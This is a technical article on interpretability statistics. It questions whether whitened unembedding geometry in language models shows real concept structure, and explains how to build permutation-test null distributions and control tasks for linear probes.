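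Golechha and colleagues ran the same code with the same settings on two other word lists. One contained six emotions, with words like "mirth" and "bliss" under joy and "anguish" under sadness. The other contained five nonsense categories, each with about a hundred unrelated words. One category began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and polytopes as the animals. The joy words clustered around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. When Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random one, the right angles and polytopes remained.

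The result for emotions is the least damaging of the three. Park and colleagues replied that some texts make words for both joy and sadness more likely, so the two are causally separable and their vectors need not point in opposite directions. They also computed both vectors from the same word lists and got a cosine of 0.22. Golechha and colleagues worried that subtracting the sadness vector won't make a model write joyfully if joy is not the opposite of sadness. But in this framework, replacing sadness with joy means adding the difference ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness.

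The results for nonsense categories and the random matrix are harder to answer. They arise from properties of high-dimensional spaces and from whitening.

### Why almost everything becomes perpendicular

If you pick two random directions in d dimensions, you can rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the second, which is a vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square has the same average, 1/d. The typical cosine is thus about 1/√d. This is 0.71 in a plane but 0.016 in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

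Trained unembedding vectors can have large ordinary cosines because many of them share a few strong components. Whitening removes this effect. For example, the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the first two vectors have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, so the first two become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

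The same thing happens with any vocabulary. Let the rows of a matrix G be the whitened vectors of V tokens in d dimensions. Whitening means that GᵀG = V·I, so the matrix P = GGᵀ/V satisfies P² = P. The squared entries in row i of P therefore add up to its diagonal entry Pᵢᵢ. The diagonal entries add up to d, so if all the whitened vectors have the same length, each of these entries is d/V. Dividing by it turns the entries of P into cosines, and the average squared cosine between a token and the others is

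$$\frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{V-d}{V-1}.$$

For LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, this gives a typical cosine of 0.015, whatever the vectors were before whitening. Training affects this value only through differences in the vectors' lengths.

This evenness has a drawback, because whitening gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) measured the effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The 95 strongest of its 768 directions made up 66% of the size of an embedding before whitening and 12% afterwards, which is their share of the dimensions. Angles between whitened vectors therefore depend mostly on directions in which the original vectors barely differed.

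The polytopes are even easier to explain. Any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and in thousands of dimensions four points practically never lie in one plane. Another category's vector is also very unlikely to fall inside the shape by chance, just as a random point in a room is very unlikely to lie on a sheet of paper. Marinov and colleagues found that the vectors for English, German, Dutch and Swedish form a tetrahedron in three language models, but the vectors of any four sets of words would almost certainly do the same.

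### Six meaningless words

Near-perpendicular vectors do not by themselves explain the prediction about animals and mammals. If ℓ_animal and ℓ_mammal were perpendicular and equally long, the step from ℓ_animal to ℓ_mammal would be at 135 degrees to ℓ_animal (a cosine of −0.71) instead of the predicted 90 degrees (a cosine of 0). Golechha and colleagues used a small example to show where the right angle comes from.

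Suppose a model has six tokens, the letters a to f, and six dimensions. Whitening then makes the six unembedding vectors exactly perpendicular, so we can choose coordinates in which a is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". If the vector of each category is the average of its tokens, we get:

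| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| ℓ_blegg | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ_lant | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant | ⅓ |
| ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg | ⅓ |
| ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) | 0 |
| ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_nant) | 0 |

Both predictions about right angles hold exactly, even though the categories are meaningless. The average of any n perpendicular token vectors of length 1 has a dot product of 1/n with itself and with the average of any subset of them. The right angle therefore appears whenever the smaller category's tokens all belong to the larger one. Subtracting the mean of all six vectors makes them slightly off perpendicular but leaves both dot products at zero. In real models, which have more tokens than dimensions, the result holds approximately.

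In response, Park and colleagues added several baselines to a second version of their paper. When they paired each category with a random parent, the right angle disappeared, so high dimension alone doesn't produce it. They then shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which turned "mammal" into a random set of words within a larger random set. The right angle remained, as expected from the six-token example.

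Finally, they computed the vectors of parent and child from different words. The right angle remained with the real vectors but not with the shuffled ones. The six tokens behave like the shuffled vectors in this test. If we compute ℓ_blegg from b and c alone, the cosine between it and the step to ℓ_lant is −0.58.

Unlike the original plots, this last comparison is good evidence that Gemma's unembedding vectors contain learned structure. But the structure is modest. For the right angle to remain after the split, the vector computed from some animals must also fit other animals, so the animal words must share a component. We would expect that of any model that predicts words well.

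A reader of the article by Golechha and colleagues raised a further doubt about the original plot, in which mammals appear in the upper right of a plane defined by the animal and mammal vectors. The word list for "animal" included the mammals, so they helped determine both axes and would end up in the upper right whatever the categories were. The reader asked why anyone would expect the nonsense version to look different. After checking the code, the reader added that the vertical axis seemed to be the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector. If so, the axes are perpendicular by construction, and the right angle between them is not evidence for the prediction. Only the line joining the tips of the two vectors, which should be vertical, can test it.

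### What the objection leaves standing

Golechha and colleagues called the right angles and polytopes "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The same criticism applies to the near-zero inner products between the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. They suggested that such inner products would be informative if they were clearly smaller than 1/√d. That would be hard to show in practice, because a direction estimated from a few dozen word pairs contains enough noise to produce cosines of about that size on its own.

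For 26 of the 27 concepts, left-out word pairs aligned with the average of the other pairs, and the objection does not apply to this result. High dimension and whitening both make unrelated vectors closer to perpendicular, so they make such alignment less likely. In an untrained matrix, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" would have a cosine of about zero with the average of the other male/female pairs.

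Selective steering is only partial evidence of learned structure. When Park and colleagues steered LLaMA-2 from male to female, the odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same. They would have barely changed with an untrained unembedding matrix either, because the steering direction and the difference between the vectors for "King" and "king" would be nearly perpendicular by chance. The odds of "queen" against "king" rose, which requires a trained model only if that pair was not used to define the direction. Otherwise the direction includes the difference between those two words' vectors, and steering would favour "queen" even if all the vectors were random.

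Related concepts can also overlap because their word pairs share a word. The change from "accept" to "accepts" and the change from "accept" to "accepting" both subtract the vector of "accept". If the three vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5 even without training. The same applies to English/French and English/German if their lists use the same English words. Overlap between concepts with no words in common is therefore stronger evidence of learned structure.

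Marinov and colleagues acknowledged that whitening can make concepts look perpendicular, so they focused on the exceptions. Among their 28 language pairs, the directions for most pairs with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to reflect how the languages are related. The direction from Italian to Portuguese even partly separated French from Spanish passages. Neither whitening nor high dimension would produce such a pattern, but Spanish and Portuguese words with the same spelling share a token, which could account for some of it. Repeating the analysis with shuffled vectors would show how much of the pattern remains, but they compared their word pairs only with random pairs.

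### Whitening along random directions

If the causal inner product matters, whitening should work better with the real covariance of the unembedding vectors than with a fake one that stretches space just as strongly along random directions. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tests this by trying to carry concept directions from one language to another within a model, for example from Spanish to German. The plain method finds the rotation that best matches the two sets of vectors. The paper's alternative whitens both sets, finds the rotation, and then undoes the whitening on the target side.

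A covariance matrix has two ingredients. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. Acharya and colleagues built fake matrices with the real eigenvalues and random eigenvectors, and ran everything again with five random seeds. They covered 17 models and four language pairs, or 68 combinations:

| Whitening with | Beats the plain rotation in | Average gain |
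|---|---|---|
| the real covariance | 50.3% of cases | 0.0009 |
| random eigenvectors, same eigenvalues | 51.0% of cases | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two has a p-value of 0.95, so a difference at least this large would arise 95% of the time if the real eigenvectors were no better than random ones. The result was similar without English, with win rates of 49.2% for the real covariance and 50.9% for the fake one. Win rates this close to 50% show hardly any benefit. Acharya and colleagues concluded that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions, not from the meaning of the eigenvectors.

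The test is evidence against using the causal inner product to match languages. It is weaker evidence against the theory, which does not predict that whitening helps with this. The test may also have used the wrong transformation. The concept directions in the rest of the paper come from embeddings, and under Park and colleagues' theory those should be multiplied by the square root of the covariance. Acharya and colleagues multiplied by the inverse of that square root, which is correct for unembedding vectors.

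### Concepts in low-variance directions

After the test failed, Acharya and colleagues asked where concept directions lie relative to the eigenvectors. For each of 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' word pairs, they computed the mean difference between the final-layer embeddings of the two sides. They then ordered the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance and compared how quickly each concept direction's squared length accumulates along that order with how quickly the variance does. A negative score means that the direction lies mainly where the unembedding vectors vary little. Scores were negative for all 17 models and averaged −0.28.

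But random directions also score negative in this test. In the eight models for which Acharya and colleagues give the figure, the top tenth of the eigenvectors contained 26–40% of the variance, while a random direction has about 10% of its squared length there. Random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28. Concept directions scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 17 models, and by 0.08 on average across all 17. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. Linear probes provide even weaker confirmation. In Qwen2.5 3B, they averaged −0.185, compared with −0.175 for random directions.

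Directions computed from the unembedding vectors showed the opposite pattern. In four models, differences within concept pairs averaged a score of about +0.07, compared with −0.10 for random token pairs. Acharya and colleagues inferred that models move concepts from high-variance to low-variance directions as they process a text.

Another explanation follows from the unification theorem, since the steering direction Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W is the word-pair direction with each component divided by the variance along it. In the earlier example with variances 4 and 1, the high-variance coordinate held 80% of the squared length of the word-pair direction, (2, 1), but 20% for the steering direction, (0.5, 1). The contrast that Acharya and colleagues found is therefore roughly what the causal inner product predicts, although many other relations between the two directions would also produce it. A sharper test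 would measure the cosine between each concept's mean difference and Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, and check whether it falls when random eigenvectors replace the real ones.

### A hierarchy with exact definitions

Mathematics is a good place to test the prediction about hierarchies because definitions determine which categories contain others. A group, for example, is by definition a special kind of monoid. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) tests the prediction using texts about 32 such structures and two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Gangloff whitened the embedding of each text's last token, computed a linear discriminant for each concept as Park and colleagues did, and measured the cosine between the parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's.

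| Case | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Prediction for a parent and its child | 0 |
| Measured for parents | −0.67 to −0.68 |
| Measured for unrelated concepts in place of parents | −0.70 |
| Two perpendicular vectors of equal length | −0.71 |

If the two vectors are equally long and have a cosine of ρ, the number in the table is −√((1−ρ)/2). The measured values correspond to a cosine of 0.08–0.10 between a concept and its parent, and 0.02 between unrelated concepts. Parents overlap slightly with their children, but the predicted right angle does not appear. Each concept had its own texts, so the word overlap that produced the right angle for bleggs and lants could not produce it here.

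Gangloff's experiment tests the causal inner product only indirectly, because he whitened with the covariance of the embeddings rather than the unembedding vectors, and because the theory doesn't cover inner layers or names of several tokens, such as "metric space". His results do show that whitening can obscure a relation. With plain mean differences, texts about a structure scored 72–85% as high on its parent's vector as the parent's own texts did, compared with a predicted 100%. After whitening and the discriminant, most of this resemblance was gone or indistinguishable from noise. Even the plain vectors reflected only how closely two structures are related, not the hierarchy. Texts scored no higher on a structure that contains theirs than on an unrelated one at the same distance in the network of definitions.

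### Is whitening better than the ordinary dot product?

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) describes whitening as a "gauge choice", one of many possible ways to measure angles. Whitening is therefore justified only if it lets researchers do something they cannot do with the ordinary dot product.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison most favourable to the causal inner product. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions, on about 186,000 unembedding vectors from Gemma 2 2B. With whitened vectors, it broke "Queen" down into understandable parts, including one for words like "king", one for words like "lady" and one for the letters "qu". Without whitening, the features had no coherent meaning. Whitening is reversible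 and so cannot add information, which means these parts must reflect something in Gemma's vectors.

However, Muchane and colleagues judged the features by eye from selected examples and gave no numbers. They also did not tune the training settings separately for unwhitened vectors, which have a different scale. A sparse autoencoder minimizes squared error, so without whitening it concentrates on the few directions with the most variance. Whitening may help simply by preventing this, whether or not it makes causally separable concepts perpendicular.

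In LLaMA-2, the choice of inner product seems to matter little. Nguyen and Leng computed directions for truthfulness and utility with both the ordinary dot product and the causal inner product, and got nearly the same vectors. Their explanation is that the unembedding vectors of LLaMA-2's chat models vary by similar amounts in most directions, so whitening changes little. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that the ordinary dot product worked well in LLaMA-2, though not in Gemma. But Nguyen and Leng's comparison was a weak test, because in their method the inner product only determines how much weight each pair of texts gets.

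Covariance matters for steering because adding a vector δ to a context vector changes the score of each token y by δ·γ(y), and the variance of this change across the vocabulary is δᵀCov(γ)δ. A push along a high-variance direction therefore disturbs the scores of many tokens at once. Acharya and colleagues observed a similar effect when they steered at middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, pushing along the part of a concept direction in the top tenth of the eigenvectors raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 4.8%, while pushing along the part in the bottom tenth raised it by 1.8%. Across five models, they kept the 13 settings in which neither push severely degraded the model. Seven of these, from four of the models, showed a significant difference, and in all seven the top-tenth push raised perplexity more.

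Less damage is an advantage only if the concept still changes, and Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the low-variance part steers as strongly. Comparing γ_W with Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W in the same model would settle this, if each were scaled to have the same effect on neutral text and scored on word pairs not used to define the direction.

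## How is a null distribution built by shuffling labels?

The tests of the causal inner product used nonsense categories and random eigenvectors to show what a method produces when there is nothing to find. For a probe, the easiest way to make this comparison is to shuffle the labels. Shuffling breaks only the connection between each text and its label. The embeddings, the number of texts about women and men, and the flexibility of the probe stay the same. The scores from many shuffles form a null distribution, and a permutation test checks where the real score falls in it.

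The theoretical chance level is a poor substitute for a null distribution built from shuffled labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a language model answers a medical question correctly. With shuffled labels, their AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the expected 0.5. But in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style, the best layer reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71–0.77, so the finding holds, but an AUROC of 0.62 found by searching the layers would be weak evidence of a real signal.

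With R², the null distribution can lie well below zero. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used ridge probes to predict 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone, from the embeddings of ten models. When they shuffled the property values, the held-out R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Always guessing the mean gives an R² of about zero, and a probe fitted to noise does worse because its predictions scatter around the mean. A held-out R² of zero can therefore be evidence of a real association.

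### The procedure

1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts and leave the embeddings where they are.
3. Run the whole analysis again, including the choice of penalty and any other step that uses the labels. Record the held-out score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

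$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

For example, suppose a probe for gender is right on 61% of held-out texts, and 4 of 999 shuffles give 61% or more. Then p = 5/1000 = 0.005, which estimates the probability of such a high score under the null hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the embeddings. Another 999 shuffles could easily give two or seven such scores, which would make the p-value 0.003 or 0.008.

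The 1 in the formula stands for the real labels. If the null hypothesis is true, they are just one more random ordering, so the real score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking and has a 5/1000 chance of landing in the top five. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that published genetics studies often used b/B instead. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/B rejects a true null hypothesis 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. If a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 of them will have a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect.

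*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula for shuffles that all differ from each other and from the real ordering. If the same shuffle can come up twice, the formula slightly overstates p, which does not increase the risk of a false positive.

Researchers are most tempted to shorten step 3. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) followed it in full. The study gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 58 of them and asked a clarifying question in response to the other 42. Jalal-Kamali trained a logistic probe to predict which it would do from the embedding of the last token before the response. With 8,192 dimensions and only 100 examples, the probe can always fit the training data perfectly, so Jalal-Kamali chose the penalty by nested cross-validation and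 repeated the whole procedure for each of 200 shuffles per layer. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the shuffled ones, which gives p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005.

### Labels that come in groups

The argument about ranks assumes that every reordering of the labels is as likely as the real one if the null hypothesis is true. This assumption, called exchangeability, fails when labels come in groups.

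When every text with the same name has the same gender label, the null distribution should come from shuffling the genders among the names, so that all of Anna's texts receive the same new label. In the earlier example, 1,000 texts share 40 names, and each name's gender is assigned by coin flip. Suppose a researcher correctly holds out whole names, and the probe is right 60% of the time. If the probe makes the same prediction for all texts with the same name, the accuracies from shuffling among names have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and roughly 15% of random assignments would give an accuracy of at least 60%. Shuffling the labels text by text would give a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, making 60% look like overwhelming evidence, because it ignores that the real labels come from only 40 coin flips.

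Shuffling by name also exposes a leak between training and test data. If the researcher holds out random texts instead of whole names, the same names can appear in both sets. The probe can then memorize the gender that a coin flip assigned to each name and score close to 100%. Shuffling text by text brings the score down to 50%, so the meaningless labels get the smallest possible p-value. When she shuffles by name, the probe memorizes the new genders just as easily, and the score on the original labels no longer stands out.

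The drawback of shuffling labels by group is that fewer assignments are possible. Eight names, four of each gender, allow only 70. Swapping "female" and "male" in every label gives the same accuracy, so p can't be lower than 2/70 ≈ 0.029, however many texts there are.

Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, showed in simulations that free shuffling makes the test invalid when both variables being compared have similar values within groups, but not when only one does. For a probe, the two variables are the embeddings and the labels. They also analysed brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, the thickness or area of the cortex seemed to be related to height, weight or body mass index in four small regions. None of these four findings stayed significant when the shuffles had to respect the family structure. In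 simulated data without dependence, these restrictions made real effects only slightly harder to detect.

### Two shuffles, two hypotheses

*Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes two kinds of restricted shuffle. One swaps whole groups, as with the names, and the other reorders observations within each group. Restricting the shuffle changes both the hypothesis being tested and the p-value.

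Suppose we have 100 newspaper articles, 80 of them about men, and 100 passages from novels, 80 of them about women. Suppose the embeddings reveal whether a text comes from a newspaper or a novel, but contain no other information about gender. A probe can still learn to be right 80% of the time by answering "male" for newspapers and "female" for novels.

| Labels shuffled | Accuracy after shuffling | Null hypothesis | Rejected? |
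|---|---|---|---|
| among all 200 texts | about 50% | Gender is unrelated to the embeddings | Yes |
| within newspapers and within novels | about 80% | Gender is unrelated to the embeddings of texts from the same source | No |

Both results are correct, because the embeddings predict gender in this collection, but only through the source. The second shuffle keeps 80 men in the newspapers and 80 women in the novels, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can also predict them from the source.

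*Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk* (Medbouhi, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) applied two restricted shuffles to the same data. Three people each rated the smell of 160 substances for qualities such as "sweet" and "musky". The study placed these 480 sets of ratings on a two-dimensional map and used linear regression to test whether each quality increased in some direction across it. Let y(o, s) be person s's rating of substance o. The first shuffle replaces it with y(σₛ(o), s), where σₛ is a separate reordering of the substances for each person. The null hypothesis is that each person's ratings are unrelated to position on the map. Because the shuffle keeps each person's ratings with that person, a habit of giving high ratings can't cause the test to reject the null hypothesis.

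The second shuffle replaces y(o, s) with y(σ(o), s), using the same reordering for everybody, and exchanges ratings only between substances that the same people had rated. If all three people found a substance sweet, their ratings move together to another place on the map. The null hypothesis is now that the substances' complete sets of ratings are interchangeable. Medbouhi and colleagues refitted the regression after each of 1,000 shuffles, and nine qualities had p-values below 0.001 under both schemes. This is unsurprising, since they had built the map from the same ratings.

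### The price of searching

A model with 24 layers offers 24 chances to find a p-value below 0.05. If the layers were independent and the concept were absent from all of them, the chance of at least one such result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71 .$$

A model's layers are not independent, because each one adds to the output of the one before. So the true chance is lower than 71%, but hard to calculate.

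A permutation test can account for choosing the best-scoring layer. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels to every layer and keeps only the highest score. She then compares the best real score with these maxima. The test doesn't assume that the layers are independent, because using the same shuffled labels in every layer preserves the correlations that the embeddings produce between layers' scores. Suppose that shuffled accuracies in every layer have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 3 points. A single layer then needs 54.9% to reach p = 0.05, while the best of 24 independent layers needs 58.6%.

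The method works for any search. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* reports a classifier tested at ten settings, ranging from the top 10% of brain connections to all of them. In each of 10,000 shuffles, the researchers tried all ten settings and kept the highest accuracy. In *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns*, the researchers shuffled labels only within the same scanning run and took the maximum over all the connectivity patterns they tested.

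If the researcher fixes the layer in advance, based on an earlier study or a separate set of texts, there is only one test and no need to correct for multiple tests. But the concept may be easier to decode in another layer.

**Corrections for many tests.** A researcher who wants a verdict on every concept or layer, not just the best one, can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes 120 permutation tests with a threshold of 0.01/120 each, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 1%. Since p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles, getting below 0.01/120 takes at least 12,000 shuffles per test.

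The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the positive results. To keep it at 5% over m tests, sort the p-values from lowest to highest and find the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its rank. That result and all those before it count as significant. Here are five invented concepts:

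| Concept | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tense | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Number | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Politeness | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Four concepts, the first four, pass under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only gender passes under Bonferroni. A few false entries are usually tolerable in a list of concepts for further study, so controlling the false discovery rate is a sensible choice. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg across layers, with 1,000 shuffles per layer, and also requires the effect to have the same direction in all four models tested.

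The choice of correction for multiple tests can determine whether any layer passes. Jalal-Kamali tested every fourth of the model's 80 layers, 20 in all. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value after a Bonferroni correction is 20/201 ≈ 0.10, so no layer could have passed at 0.05. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, all 16 layers with p ≈ 0.005 pass easily.

### The shortcut for ridge

With 24 layers, 5 folds and 1,000 shuffles, a researcher has to fit 120,000 probes, even before choosing any penalties. Ridge regression makes almost all of this work unnecessary. Let text i be in fold k, and let X₋ₖ and y₋ₖ be the embeddings and labels of all the texts outside that fold. The probe's held-out prediction for text i is

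$$\hat y_i = x_i^\top\big(X_{-k}^\top X_{-k}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}X_{-k}^\top\, y_{-k} .$$

Everything to the left of y₋ₖ depends only on the embeddings, the folds and the penalty. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of labels, and the weights stay the same when the labels change. If we collect the weights for all the texts in a matrix Π, we get

$$\hat y = \Pi y ,$$

where Πᵢⱼ is zero whenever texts i and j are in the same fold. Centring the labels on the training folds is also a weighted sum, so it can go into Π as well.

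For example, take four one-dimensional embeddings, 1, 2, −1 and −2. Put the first and third in one fold and the second and fourth in the other, set λ = 2, and fix the offset at zero. Then

$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&0&-0.2\\0.5&0&-0.5&0\\0&-0.2&0&0.2\\-0.5&0&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The real labels (1, 1, −1, −1) give the predictions (0.4, 1, −0.4, −1), which all have the right sign. We can compute the predictions for the shuffled labels (1, −1, −1, 1) without refitting any probe. They are (−0.4, 1, 0.4, −1), and all have the wrong sign.

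Braun timed the shortcut on two sets of 1,000 texts with 2,048-dimensional embeddings. Building Π took 6.5 seconds, and 2,000 shuffles then took 2.4 seconds. Refitting the probe for each shuffle would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) gives a similar shortcut for linear discriminant analysis. Logistic regression has no such shortcut because its predictions are not weighted sums of the labels.

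The shortcut fails if λ is chosen using the labels. The penalty would then be tuned to the real labels, giving the real score an advantage that the shuffled scores don't have. Braun describes Π as independent of the labels but also says that λ is determined by an inner split of the training data. These statements conflict if that choice uses the labels.

There are two simple ways to choose the penalty λ. One is to fix it in advance or set it by a rule that uses only the embeddings, such as a target for the effective degrees of freedom. The other is to compute the matrices for every candidate penalty once, including those for the inner folds, and then choose the penalty separately for each shuffle. This takes more memory, but each shuffle still needs only multiplications.

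### What happens when part of the analysis stays fixed

Braun wanted to know whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training, and trained a probe to distinguish them from similar questions the model had not seen. The probe could succeed because the model had memorized the benchmark questions or because the two sets differed as texts. Braun therefore defined *excess separability* as the probe's accuracy minus that of a classifier that uses only text features, such as length and vocabulary.

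In simulations where the two sets differed as texts but the model had memorized nothing, a test based on this measure rejected the true null hypothesis 3% of the time with 96 text features, 53% with 400, and 99% with 1,200. The text classifier learned less well with more features, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the probe's lead over it grew. Shuffling can't correct for this, because both classifiers score about 50% on shuffled labels and the lead disappears.

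Braun then tested how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, since the text classifier's score cancels out of that comparison. Simulations compared two ways to get a p-value for the change. A bootstrap, which draws new samples from the questions with replacement, was run without refitting the probe. At a 5% threshold, it rejected a true null hypothesis 3.0–8.7% of the time, depending on the setting. Permutations that refitted the probe did so 2.0–2.5% of the time. Each of these rates could be off by about three percentage points, because there were only 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting. Refitting is preferable whatever the exact rates, because the bootstrap without it ignores that different training questions would have produced a different probe.

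The permutation test had a similar problem. Differences between texts can be easier to decode in some layers than in others, so Braun estimated a baseline by randomly splitting the unseen questions into two sets with different texts, then subtracted it. The test didn't account for how much this baseline would vary with a different split.

This mattered for two models that other researchers had deliberately trained on randomly chosen questions from a benchmark. One model had seen the questions 7 times and the other 50 times. Braun tested both models on the same questions, once with only a short opening of each and once with the full text. One of the four tests was significant (p = 0.0075), for the model that had seen the questions 7 times. Braun then estimated the baseline with eight different splits and found that, for that test, its standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the null distribution.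 Together, the two sources of chance have a spread √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times as wide as the null distribution alone, so the result was 1.5 standard deviations out instead of 2.4. The p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun withdrew the verdict.

### A test on scored mental states

Zhao's 636 sentences, scored on a scale from despair to peace, are a simpler case. Zhao fitted ridge probes to the embeddings of five models and averaged the held-out R² over 20 random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training. The averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.79. Zhao then shuffled the scores 200 times and repeated the procedure after each shuffle, using the same 20 splits. No shuffle gave an R² near the real one for any model. The same was true when probes sorted the sentences into seven ordered categories, so all ten tests gave the lowest p-value possible with 200 shuffles, 1/201 ≈ 0.005.

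These identical p-values mean only that 200 shuffles were too few to tell the results apart. They still pass a Bonferroni correction, since 10/201 is 0.0498, just below 0.05.

The R² test for Qwen2.5-3B was the only one of the five that did not repeat every step on the shuffled scores. Zhao chose layer 24 after a preliminary search that used the real scores, and the shuffles did not include this search. The p-value for that model is therefore slightly too low in principle, but this hardly matters because shuffled scores gave an R² near chance level, and picking the best of a few dozen layers would not raise it to 0.78. Free shuffling also assumes that the sentences are independent. If some were close paraphrases of each other, the test would need to keep them together.

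Shuffled scores can also help judge a direction. Directions fitted to them are a fairer comparison for Zhao's probe direction than random directions, because they share ridge regression's bias towards high variance. They captured much less variance than the probe direction did. When Zhao removed the probe direction from Qwen's embeddings, the R² of a new probe fell from 0.78 to 0.27, whereas removing a direction fitted to shuffled scores left it at 0.78.

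The study's weakness is that its null hypothesis was never plausible. The sentences were written to express particular states of mind, so their words alone should predict the scores. A ridge probe using only word and word-pair frequencies got an R² of 0.44. The gap between 0.44 and 0.78 is better evidence about the models than any p-value in the study.

### What a rejection shows

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found "a real class structure in the data". For a probe, rejecting the null hypothesis shows that embeddings and labels are associated in the population of texts sampled, but the association may be weak. With 10,000 independent texts, shuffled accuracies have a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so an accuracy of 52% is highly significant even though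 the probe is barely better than guessing.

The association may also have little to do with the model's training, since even an untrained network passes on information about its input. It may not involve the named concept either, because the classes may differ in length, topic or wording. Jalal-Kamali's probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87 in predicting when Llama 3.3 70B would ask for clarification. A probe on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.72 with the same labels, although that model had not written any of the responses. Requests that led to clarifying questions tended to be more ambiguous, and a model can represent that ambiguity even when another model writes the response.

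## How much of the score comes from the probe or from an untrained network?

Suppose a probe for gender classifies 95% of held-out texts correctly, and probes trained on shuffled labels score far lower. The embeddings must contain information that helps predict gender, but that information may only be which words occur in the text. The probe may have learned from its training labels which of those words refer to women. The model may not even have needed training, because a network with random weights also turns different words into different vectors. If it turns "she" into (0.3, −1.1) and "he" into (−0.8, 0.4), a probe with the weights (1.1, −1.5) outputs 1.98 for "she" and −1.48 for "he". Shuffling the labels can't reveal either problem, because it also breaks the link between words and labels.

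### Random labels that a probe can memorize

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. They used a standard collection of English sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

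For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag every time the word occurred. "Queen" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence, and "the" as a number. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

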